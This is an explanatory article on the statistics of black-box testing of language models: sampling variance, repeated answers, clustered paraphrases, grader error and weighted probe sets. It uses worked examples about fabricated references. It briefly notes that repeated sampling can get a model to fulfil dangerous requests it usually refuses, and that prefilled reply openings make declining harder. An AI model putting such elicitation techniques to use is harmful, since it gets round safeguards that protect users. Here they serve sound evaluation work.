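# Black-box testing of large language models: what statistics on inputs and outputs can establish

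## What does a black-box test of a language model measure?

A black-box test of a large language model is an experiment on the model's answers. The tester sends the model many inputs, scores the answers and computes statistics from the scores, without looking at the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity while it computes an answer. Access limited to sending inputs and seeing outputs is called black-box access. Most outside evaluators of AI systems currently work with it, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

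Black-box testing comes from software engineering, where testers have long checked what a program returns without reading its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it to language systems with CheckList, a tool that fills sentence templates with many words and counts how often a system gets the result wrong. One commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4% of a set of simple negated sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". Standard benchmarks at the time rated such systems about as accurate as people.

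### One answer is one draw

The systems in that experiment were classifiers, which normally give the same sentence the same label every time. A large language model can give different answers to the same input. It builds each answer from tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore assigns each input a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user sees a single draw from it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) argue in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that a single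 response is not enough to characterise how the model behaves, even on that one input.

Many interfaces have offered a setting called temperature, which at low values reduces randomness by making the software favour the most likely tokens. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature also changes the average score, so a tester who does it no longer measures the behaviour that ordinary users see.

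Take an assistant that answers medical questions and backs its answers with references, and that sometimes cites a source that does not exist. The failure is common enough to matter. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and put the number of invented ones at 146,932 for 2025 alone, which is meant as a conservative figure. For any given question *x*, the assistant has some chance of inventing a source when it answers once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability:

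*p(x)* = the probability that one answer, drawn from the model's distribution for *x*, shows the behaviour.

A single answer either shows the behaviour or does not, while *p(x)* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues found many inputs for which *p(x)* was above 0 but below 0.01. These included requests for dangerous instructions that the model refused on most attempts but sometimes fulfilled when the researchers repeated them enough times.

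Users, of course, do not send one question over and over. They send a whole population of inputs. The population about which the tester wants to support a claim, for instance next month's real traffic, is the target distribution *D*. Averaging over it gives the behaviour rate:

*r* = E[*p(x)*], with *x* drawn from *D*.

This is the chance that a random user with a random question gets an invented source. Two assistants can have the same average but differ on individual questions. Suppose assistant A has *p(x)* = 0.1 on every question, while assistant B always invents a source on one tenth of the questions (those about rare diseases, say) and never on the rest. Both have a behaviour rate of 10%. If a user distrusts a reference and asks the same question again, A will usually give a real one, but B will invent a source every time the question is about a rare disease.

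An estimate of *r* can go wrong in three places. The tester may happen to draw an unusual batch of inputs; the model may happen to give an untypical answer to an input; and the grader, meaning the person, rule or second model that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour, may score the answer wrongly. Wang separates the contributions of inputs and answers with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a score that is either 0 or 1 it reads

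*r*(1 − *r*) = Var[*p(x)*] + E[*p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*)].

The left side is the variance of a single score for a single random input. The first term on the right comes from differences between inputs, and the second from differences between answers to the same input. For both assistants, the left side is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. All of this variance comes from the answers for A and from the inputs for B, so repeating each question would reduce the variance of the estimate for A but not for B.

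Real models show milder versions of this contrast. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested a group of models on two sets of problems, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. The models averaged roughly 83% on both sets, but NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes more consistent results on each table question than on each argument question, and larger differences between table questions. Graders can add more variation than either of these sources. *CyclicJudge* (2026) divided the variation in scores for simulated therapy sessions among scenarios, generated conversations and the language models that graded them, and the graders' component was about ten times either of the others. Testing more inputs averages out chance variation but does not remove a grader's bias.

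### One probe from start to finish

Suppose a hospital library wants to know how often its assistant invents references. The tester first has to define the behaviour and the target distribution. Here, the behaviour is giving an answer with a reference whose title matches no published work, and the target distribution is the questions that hospital staff will send next month. Each input the tester sends is a probe, and the probes together make up the probe set. One probe might read: "Does vitamin D prevent hip fractures in people over 70? Give one reference, with title, authors, journal, year and identifier."

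The tester sends the probe in a fresh session, so that no earlier conversation can affect the answer, and with the settings that the staff themselves use. The model returns a short answer and a reference with a plausible title in a real journal. The grader then has to decide whether the reference exists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that would also work here. Software searched four bibliographic indexes for each title and picked out near-identical ones, and a person then reviewed every candidate match. Suppose the search finds nothing, so the answer scores 1. The tester sends the same question nine more times. If three of the ten answers score 1, the estimate of *p(x)* for this probe is 0.3. The tester does the same with, say, 200 probes drawn at random from *D*, and the average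 of the 200 estimates is the estimate of the behaviour rate.

In this procedure, deciding what to count matters as much as the calculation, because it can change which model looks better. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, passages from biomedical papers with one reference missing and asked for the reference. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, fabricated a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate of any model, but it declined to give one in 52.1%. With refusals excluded, its fabrication rate was 21.3%, higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fabricated 13.0% of the time and hardly ever declined.

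The result also depends on the definition of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with a working identifier at almost the same rate (77.6% and 76.6% of responses). When the journal, year and authors also had to be right, their scores fell to 54.6% and 19.9%. Sonnet 4.5 fell further because it tended to get the first author right and make up the rest.

A confidence interval also applies only to a particular population of inputs. Topaz and colleagues found that 55.4% of responses across all models were fabrications, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.2% to 60.5%. They computed the interval by resampling their 69 passages, which treats them as a sample from a larger population of similar passages. NIST likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Here that population is unusual, because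 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print and the prompts demanded complete bibliographic details. The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling passages of this kind, but not for how they differ from what hospital staff will ask next month. Topaz and colleagues warn that rates in natural use may differ.

### What the tester can see and control

The library's tester saw only text, but some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a chosen answer gives the logarithm of that answer's probability, so the tester can compute how likely the answer is without having to sample it. Jones and colleagues used this to measure probabilities that would have taken a great deal of sampling to estimate. However, a behaviour usually covers many possible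 answers. An assistant can invent a reference in countless ways, so the probability of any one invented reference is only a lower bound on *p(x)*, possibly a very low one.

A tester may also include the first words of the model's reply in the request and have the model continue from there, which Anthropic calls prefill. The opening "The best reference is" makes it harder for the assistant to decline. The tester then learns how the assistant behaves after that opening, which can be useful but is not *p(x)* for the original question.

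White-box access, the most extensive kind, is the ability to read, and usually to alter, the model's weights and internal activity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Anyone who has the weights can also compute log-probabilities and sample text. Terms for intermediate levels of access vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities as "grey-box" access.

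Outsiders testing recent commercial models often get little besides text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set the temperature or use prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* states that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message for requesting log-probabilities from reasoning models, though GPT-5.1 still returned some.

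Testers also rarely have access to a bare model. A company that deploys an assistant normally adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), chooses the sampling settings, and may add web search or filters on inputs and outputs. All of these affect the answer, so *p(x)* is a property of the whole system and changes when any part of it does. This makes it harder to find out what the model could do, since, as Charnock and colleagues note, deployed safeguards can hide its real abilities. But the hospital library needs to test the whole system, because that is what its staff use.

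A rate measured on one system may not hold for another. Topaz and colleagues tested models without web search, so their rates do not apply to a product that has it. The library also cannot assume that search will bring the rate to zero, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports invented references from models that could search the web.

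### Five kinds of claim

People use test results to support claims of very different strength. For the library's assistant they might be, from the easiest to the hardest to establish:

1. The assistant can invent a reference.
2. It invents one in 4% of its answers to staff questions.
3. It does so less often than the assistant the library used last year.
4. It never does so.
5. It does so because it assembles plausible titles out of familiar parts, and not because it repeats false references from its training text.

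One confirmed case is enough to show that the failure can happen. The tester can search for it with whatever questions seem most likely to produce it, and the grader has to be right only about that one answer. But cases found this way can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens. If a tester finds ten invented references by deliberately searching for them, the library still doesn't know how often its staff will encounter one. To estimate that rate, the tester needs enough probes that represent the target distribution and a grader whose error rate is low or at least known.

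To show that two systems differ, a tester has to measure a rate for each under comparable conditions and then rule out chance as the cause of any difference. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The standard deviation of such a count is 5, so chance could easily produce a gap of two. A large sample is not enough if the conditions differ. Topaz and colleagues had 24,518 classified responses but still called their comparisons between models descriptive, because the number of responses and the passages covered varied from model to model.

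"Never" is even harder to establish, because a perfect system and one that fails very rarely would both be expected to produce a clean test. If the failure rate is far below 1/*n*, a test with *n* independent inputs will almost always find no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller. Researchers studying animal behaviour met a version of this problem long ago, and Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, take from them the rule that failing to detect a capacity does not establish its absence.

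The last claim on the list is about mechanism, the internal computation by which a model turns an input into an output. Even unlimited answers may not be enough to establish such a claim. Cherep and colleagues imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. The discount alone does not reveal which method each negotiator used. The citation test had the same limitation. When a published passage contained a fabricated reference, the models rarely produced a similar one, and the average similarity between the titles was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence against simple copying of those particular fabrications. Topaz and colleagues say only that it is consistent with fresh invention, and they do not infer that the models share a mechanism. They are right not to, since two models could produce equally new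 titles by quite different computations and get the same score.

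## How many inputs and repeated answers does an estimate need?

The tester in the hospital library asked 200 questions ten times each, for a total of 2,000 answers. The same budget would have paid for one answer to each of 2,000 different questions. For estimating a behaviour rate, asking more questions is nearly always better than repeating the same ones.

### The variance of an estimated rate

Suppose the tester draws *n* inputs independently from the target distribution and collects *k* answers to each. For any one input, a single score has variance *p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*), and the average of *k* independent scores has variance *p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*)/*k*. By the law of total variance, the average score of a randomly chosen input therefore has variance Var[*p(x)*] + E[*p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*)]/*k*. The estimated rate is the mean of *n* such averages, so its variance is

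( Var[*p(x)*] + E[*p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*)]/*k* ) / *n*.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out the formula for language models when developers rarely published error bars with their benchmark scores.

Now suppose the library's assistant invents a source half the time on one fifth of the questions, and never on the rest. The behaviour rate is 10%. The variance between inputs is 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04, and the average variance between answers to the same input is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With 1,000 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. Getting nine more answers to every question reduces it to 0.67. Asking 9,000 new questions once each instead reduces it to 0.30. Even an unlimited number of answers to the original 1,000 questions would leave a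 standard error of 0.63, because the tester would know *p(x)* exactly for only those questions.

When each input gets one answer, the two variances add up to *r*(1 − *r*), so a rough guess at the rate is enough to plan a test. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For a rate near 10%, an interval of plus or minus two percentage points requires about 860 inputs, and plus or minus one point requires about 3,460.

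The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When a small test finds no failures, the method is useless, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to about 16% for no failures in 20 questions.

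### When repeated answers are worth buying

If only the total number of answers is limited, to *B* = *nk*, the variance of the estimate is (*k* Var[*p(x)*] + E[*p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*)])/*B*. This grows with *k* whenever *p(x)* varies between inputs, so the best choice is one answer per input. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a plan that added new questions first and then varied the wording of the prompt.

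New questions are often more expensive than new answers, though. A specialist may have to write each one, or the supply may be limited. If a new question costs *c* times as much as an answer, the variance is smallest at

*k* = √( *c* × E[*p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*)] / Var[*p(x)*] ).

In the library's case, where questions cost 20 times as much as answers, this gives five answers per question. Returns diminish quickly after that. In Miller's example of a test with *p(x)* spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

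Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness changes the behaviour under test and can make the estimate worse. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test with the same even spread, a temperature of zero turns every *p(x)* into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

Repeated answers also show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few questions. A second answer to some of the questions is enough to start separating the variance between questions from the variance between answers to the same question.

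### A fixed set of questions or the population behind it

Sometimes the tester wants to know about a fixed set of questions rather than the population they come from. The library, for example, might have a list of 1,000 standard queries and want to know how the assistant does on exactly those. The variance between inputs then drops out of the formula, because the test includes every question in the target. This makes repetition very effective. In the worked case, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the standard error from 0.71 to 0.22 points, compared with 0.95 to 0.67 when the target is a population.

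*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In its tests of 22 models on three benchmarks, the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population of questions. A buyer choosing between two assistants usually cares about the population and so needs the wider interval.

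A tester with a fixed target still needs some repeats to know how precise the result is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, describe 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each, where the target is the average over all 4,400 runs. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact answer, but the tester can't tell from those runs that the five agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, for a total of 1,100 runs. If few of the paired runs disagree, a narrow interval is justified. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

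Keller and colleagues also propose analysing results with a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this treats the log-odds of a correct answer, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], as the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Using log-odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The analysis is "mixed" because it treats some quantities, here the abilities, as fixed unknowns and others, here the difficulties, as random draws from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. Fitting the mixed model to the 22 sets of results gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, as well as an estimate of each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated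 difficulties.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, usually including that the difficulties follow a bell curve. That may be reasonable for exam questions, but it would be a bad description of the library's assistant, which has no chance of failing on four fifths of the questions and an even chance of failing on the rest. A tester who fitted the model anyway could get a misleading interval. NIST notes that there are some ways to check the assumptions using the fitted model.

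*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a Bayesian version. It handles repeats within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within broader domains, and it uses results from other groups to help estimate those with few results. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single task costs hundreds of dollars to run.

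### Twenty paraphrases are not twenty questions

These formulas all assume that the tester draws inputs independently. Many testers instead write a modest number of questions and have a language model rephrase each one. If the assistant invents a source for one phrasing of a question, it will probably do so for other phrasings, so each paraphrase adds less information than a new question would.

Let *m* be the number of probes in each cluster and ρ the correlation between the scores of two probes in the same cluster. The variance of the average of a cluster's scores is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the scores were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of probes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent probes that would give the same precision.

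Suppose a test contains 20 paraphrases of each of 100 questions, and the correlation ρ between answers to paraphrases of the same question is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 2,000 probes are worth about 190 independent ones. Adding more paraphrases hardly helps, because the paraphrases of one question can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 2 independent probes, which limits the 100 questions to 200.

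Repeated answers to the same input also form a cluster. In the library's case, ρ is the share of the variance that lies between inputs, 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. With ten answers per question, the design effect is 5, so 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions give an estimate as precise as 2,000 independent answers would. The standard error is 0.67 points, as before.

How much clustering reduces precision depends on ρ, which the tester has to measure. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of one template for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes variants of school maths problems from templates. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, against 9.2 points for 100 problems from only ten templates. Going from five variants per template to ten reduced the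 standard deviation by only about 2%. The correlation was much lower, about 0.04, between tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Studies of behaviour have the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of whether Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15. The data were therefore equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between model generations remained in a reanalysis by prompt.

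Because responses cluster by prompt, it is also important to state whether a rate counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a safety disclosure that reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the disclosure did not state how many of the 1,640 responses had failed. If one failed response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the share of failed responses in the test could have been anything from 0.2% to 1.2%.

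An analyst can correct for clustering after the test by computing clustered standard errors, which account for how much scores in the same cluster vary together. Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. But the correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's test with ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Widening the ordinary intervals using a value of ρ from earlier data raised it to nearly 95%.

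### Comparing two models

Suppose the library is considering a new assistant that invents a source 40% of the time on the difficult fifth of questions, where the old one does so 50% of the time. Its behaviour rate is 8%, two points lower. The tester could give each assistant its own random set of questions, in which case the variances of the two estimates add up. But it is better to give both the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. The variance of the estimated difference is then

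( Var[*p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*)] + (E[*p*₁(*x*)(1 − *p*₁(*x*))] + E[*p*₂(*x*)(1 − *p*₂(*x*))])/*k* ) / *n*,

where the subscripts stand for the two assistants. Difficulty that they share cancels out. For the library, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Questions × answers, per assistant | Old assistant's rate | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
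| 1,000 × 1 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Repeating answers helps much more in the last column, where pairing has removed the variance due to shared difficulty. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the randomness of individual answers, which averaging over repeated answers reduces. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions therefore give almost as precise an estimate as one answer to each of 10,000.

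Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the variance between repeated answers to the same question is typically larger than the variance between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing the results by question reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all came from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the pattern may not hold for behaviours such as inventing sources.

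Before running a comparison, the tester should calculate its power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. With 1,000 shared questions and one answer to each, the library's true difference of two points is only twice the standard error, so a test at the usual 5% significance level would miss it about half the time. The number of questions needed for 80% power is about 7.85 times the bracketed part of the formula above, divided by the square of the difference. For the library, this is about 1,950 questions with one answer each, or 225 with ten answers each. Miller calculated that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions if their question scores have a correlation of 0.5 and their answers have no randomness, and suggested that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

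Testing many behaviours at once makes false alarms more likely. If the two assistants were identical and the tester compared them on 60 behaviours at the 5% level, about three comparisons would look significant by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives this figure for 60 tests in general. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Here it would require about 2.2 times as many questions for the same power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the differences reported. It suits a broad search whose findings the tester will check again. Bonferroni would be better for a library about to cancel a contract over one finding.

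A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not pair the models' answers question by question. Pairing might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

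### Errors that more inputs do not reduce

A tester also has to choose a prompt template, a grader and a temperature. Each choice can shift all the scores together, and then adding inputs does nothing to average the shift out. Messing's study measures these effects by scoring the same items under many combinations of templates, graders and settings, with repeated calls for each combination, and estimating how much each factor contributes. In simplified form, the variance of the final score is

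σ²(items)/*n* + σ²(templates)/*t* + σ²(graders)/*g* + interactions,

where *t* and *g* are the numbers of templates and graders over which the tester averages. Only some of the terms shrink as *n* grows. Suppose that the choice of grader typically moves the library's estimate by two points. With 1,000 questions the total standard error is then 2.2 points instead of 0.95, and 10,000 questions reduce it only to 2.0. Averaging three graders on the original 1,000 questions would bring it down to about 1.5.

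Messing applied the method to 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three language models as graders. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Interactions between the grader and the items or prompt wordings accounted for most of another 30%. Prompt wording and temperature had very little effect on their own. In this test and another that labelled political content, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many grader calls.

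The extra graders have to be different models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item by the same model, so ten ratings gave only as much information as between one and two independent ones.

More data can make the stated uncertainty more misleading. Messing had language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, and took the average over three graders and five prompts as the true value. Intervals based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from one grader and prompt.

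Which sources of variation belong in the error bar depends on the claim. If the library's staff always use the assistant with the same system prompt and temperature, those settings are part of the system under test, and there is no reason to average over others. Variation between graders still belongs in the error bar, because the grader is part of the measurement and doesn't affect what staff receive. A developer who claims that a model is safe under whatever instructions a customer might write must also include variation between prompts.

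The size of each component also depends on which alternatives the tester includes. In Messing's MMLU analysis, four prompt templates gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth template did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that template because it did not meet the required answer format. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

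## Which inputs should be drawn, and how should they be weighted?

Like prompt wording and graders, the choice of inputs shifts every score together, often by much more, because a behaviour rate depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced harassment that breaks the company's rules 17.8% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. On conversations resembling recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated the rate at 0.056% of responses, about 320 times lower. OpenAI warns that the error rates on difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

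### Four sources of probes

A tester can write the probes, have a language model generate them, collect inputs that caused failures before, or draw them from real traffic.

Hand-written probes are good for showing that a failure can happen. Their writer can target situations that rarely occur in traffic and prepare the correct answers in advance. For rare but severe risks, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) rates targeted tests above samples of ordinary traffic. But the failure rate on hand-written probes applies only to those probes, because nobody knows how likely users are to send similar inputs.

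A language model can produce thousands of probes with little effort and vary one feature at a time. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite questions from three benchmarks in the style of 1,200 invented people, who differed in traits such as occupation, native language and education. They discarded rewrites that had lost the information needed for the answer. For a single model, the effect of the rewriting still varied by 15% to 80% across groups of personas. This is good evidence that performance depends on writing style, but it does not measure performance for real users. Truong and colleagues do not claim that their rewrites match how real people write.

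Developers often collect real conversations in which earlier models failed. OpenAI built its difficult prompts this way, and in September 2026 it again used challenging requests from traffic and human attackers to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a set shows whether a new model still makes the old mistakes, but it can mislead as a comparison of overall safety. Suppose the old model fails only on tax questions, the new one fails only on divorce questions, and the two topics are equally common. The new model gets a perfect score on a set of the old model's failures, even though both models have the same behaviour rate.

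Software can speed up the search for difficult inputs. OpenAI has a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find inputs valuable for safety evaluation. A tester can use the results of such a search to estimate the behaviour rate only if they know how likely each input was to be selected.

A random sample of real traffic lets a tester directly estimate how often users meet a failure, but only for the traffic that the tester could sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on ChatGPT conversations but had to leave out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only the remaining conversations.

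### Sampling some groups more heavily

A uniform sample of traffic is an expensive way to study a failure that is concentrated in a small group of inputs. Suppose the hospital library wants to know how often its assistant cites a law that does not exist. Legal questions make up 1% of the traffic, and the assistant invents a law in 5% of its answers to them. For all other questions the figure is 0.01%. The behaviour rate is

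0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.060%.

If the tester draws 10,000 questions uniformly, about 100 will be legal questions, and the model will fail about six of the 10,000. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.0245 percentage points, which is 41% of the rate.

The tester could instead divide the traffic into groups, which statisticians call strata, and decide how many probes to draw from each. Let *W*ₕ be the share of traffic in stratum *h*, and *r̂*ₕ the failure rate among the *n*ₕ probes from that stratum. The estimate of the behaviour rate and its variance are

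*r̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *r̂*ₕ  and  Var(*r̂*) = Σ *W*ₕ² σₕ² / *n*ₕ,

where σₕ² is the variance of a single score in the stratum, or *r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ) when each input gets one answer. Because each stratum counts according to its share of traffic, the estimate is right on average however the tester divides the probes, as long as every stratum gets some.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a fixed total of *n* probes to make the variance as small as possible:

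*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕσₕ / Σ *W*ⱼσⱼ.

A stratum gets more probes if it is large or if its scores vary a lot. For the library, the standard deviation of a score is 0.218 for legal questions and 0.010 for the others, so the best split is about 1,800 legal questions and 8,200 others. This halves the standard error to 0.0121 points. Uniform sampling would need about 41,000 probes to reach the same precision.

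| Design (10,000 probes) | Legal | Other | Average result | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 0.060% | 0.0245 |
| Strata in proportion to traffic | 100 | 9,900 | 0.060% | 0.0240 |
| Half and half, weighted | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.0143 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,804 | 8,196 | 0.060% | 0.0121 |
| Half and half, unweighted | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% | 0.15 |

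A tester who draws 5,000 questions of each kind and averages the scores will report about 2.5%, which is 42 times too high. The usual 95% interval would run from 2.2% to 2.8%, so the tester could not detect the mistake from the result. With the right weights, the same data give a better estimate than a uniform sample does.

Neyman's rule requires knowing the standard deviations in advance, and a bad guess can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the tester assumes that only legal questions matter and draws 9,900 of them and 100 others. The standard error rises to 0.099 points, four times that of a uniform sample. In 99 out of 100 such tests, the 100 other questions would produce no failures. The estimate would then be near 0.05% with a calculated standard error of only 0.002 points, and the interval would almost always miss the true rate. The best split has a milder version of the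 same problem, because its 8,196 other questions have a 44% chance of producing no failures.

### Weighting individual inputs

Stratified estimates are a special case of importance weighting, which can give every input its own weight. Let *D(x)* be the probability that a random user's question is *x*, and *Q(x)* the probability that the tester's procedure draws it. The score for *x* gets the weight

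*w(x)* = *D(x)* / *Q(x)*,

a ratio that textbooks often write as *p*/*q*. The average of the weighted scores is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour rate, because an input that the tester draws ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. In the half-and-half sample, each legal question has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other question 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

Very uneven weights reduce precision, because a few probes then determine most of the result. A common formula for the effective sample size is

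*n*(eff) = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

For the half-and-half sample, this formula gives about 5,100, but the weighted estimate of how often the model invents laws was as precise as one from 29,000 uniform probes. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the scores. That would be right for a behaviour that is equally common on legal and other questions, such as answering in the wrong language. Invented laws occur mostly on legal questions, so the extra legal probes made the estimate more precise. How efficient a probe set is therefore depends on the behaviour being measured.

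The loss is greatest when the procedure rarely draws inputs that are common in traffic. Suppose vague follow-up questions make up 20% of traffic but only 0.1% of a set of 10,000 model-generated probes. About ten probes then have a weight of 200 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 250.

Nobody knows *Q(x)* for hand-written probes and old benchmarks. The tester can still sort the probes into categories and weight each category to match its share of the traffic, a method called post-stratification. Truong and colleagues used it to restore the original mix of easy and difficult questions after discarding the faulty rewrites. When used to estimate a rate in traffic, the method assumes that the probes in each category resemble the traffic in that category. This assumption may fail if, for example, a lawyer carefully worded the probes about consent forms but the real questions come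 from nurses in a hurry.

### Letting a second model choose the probes

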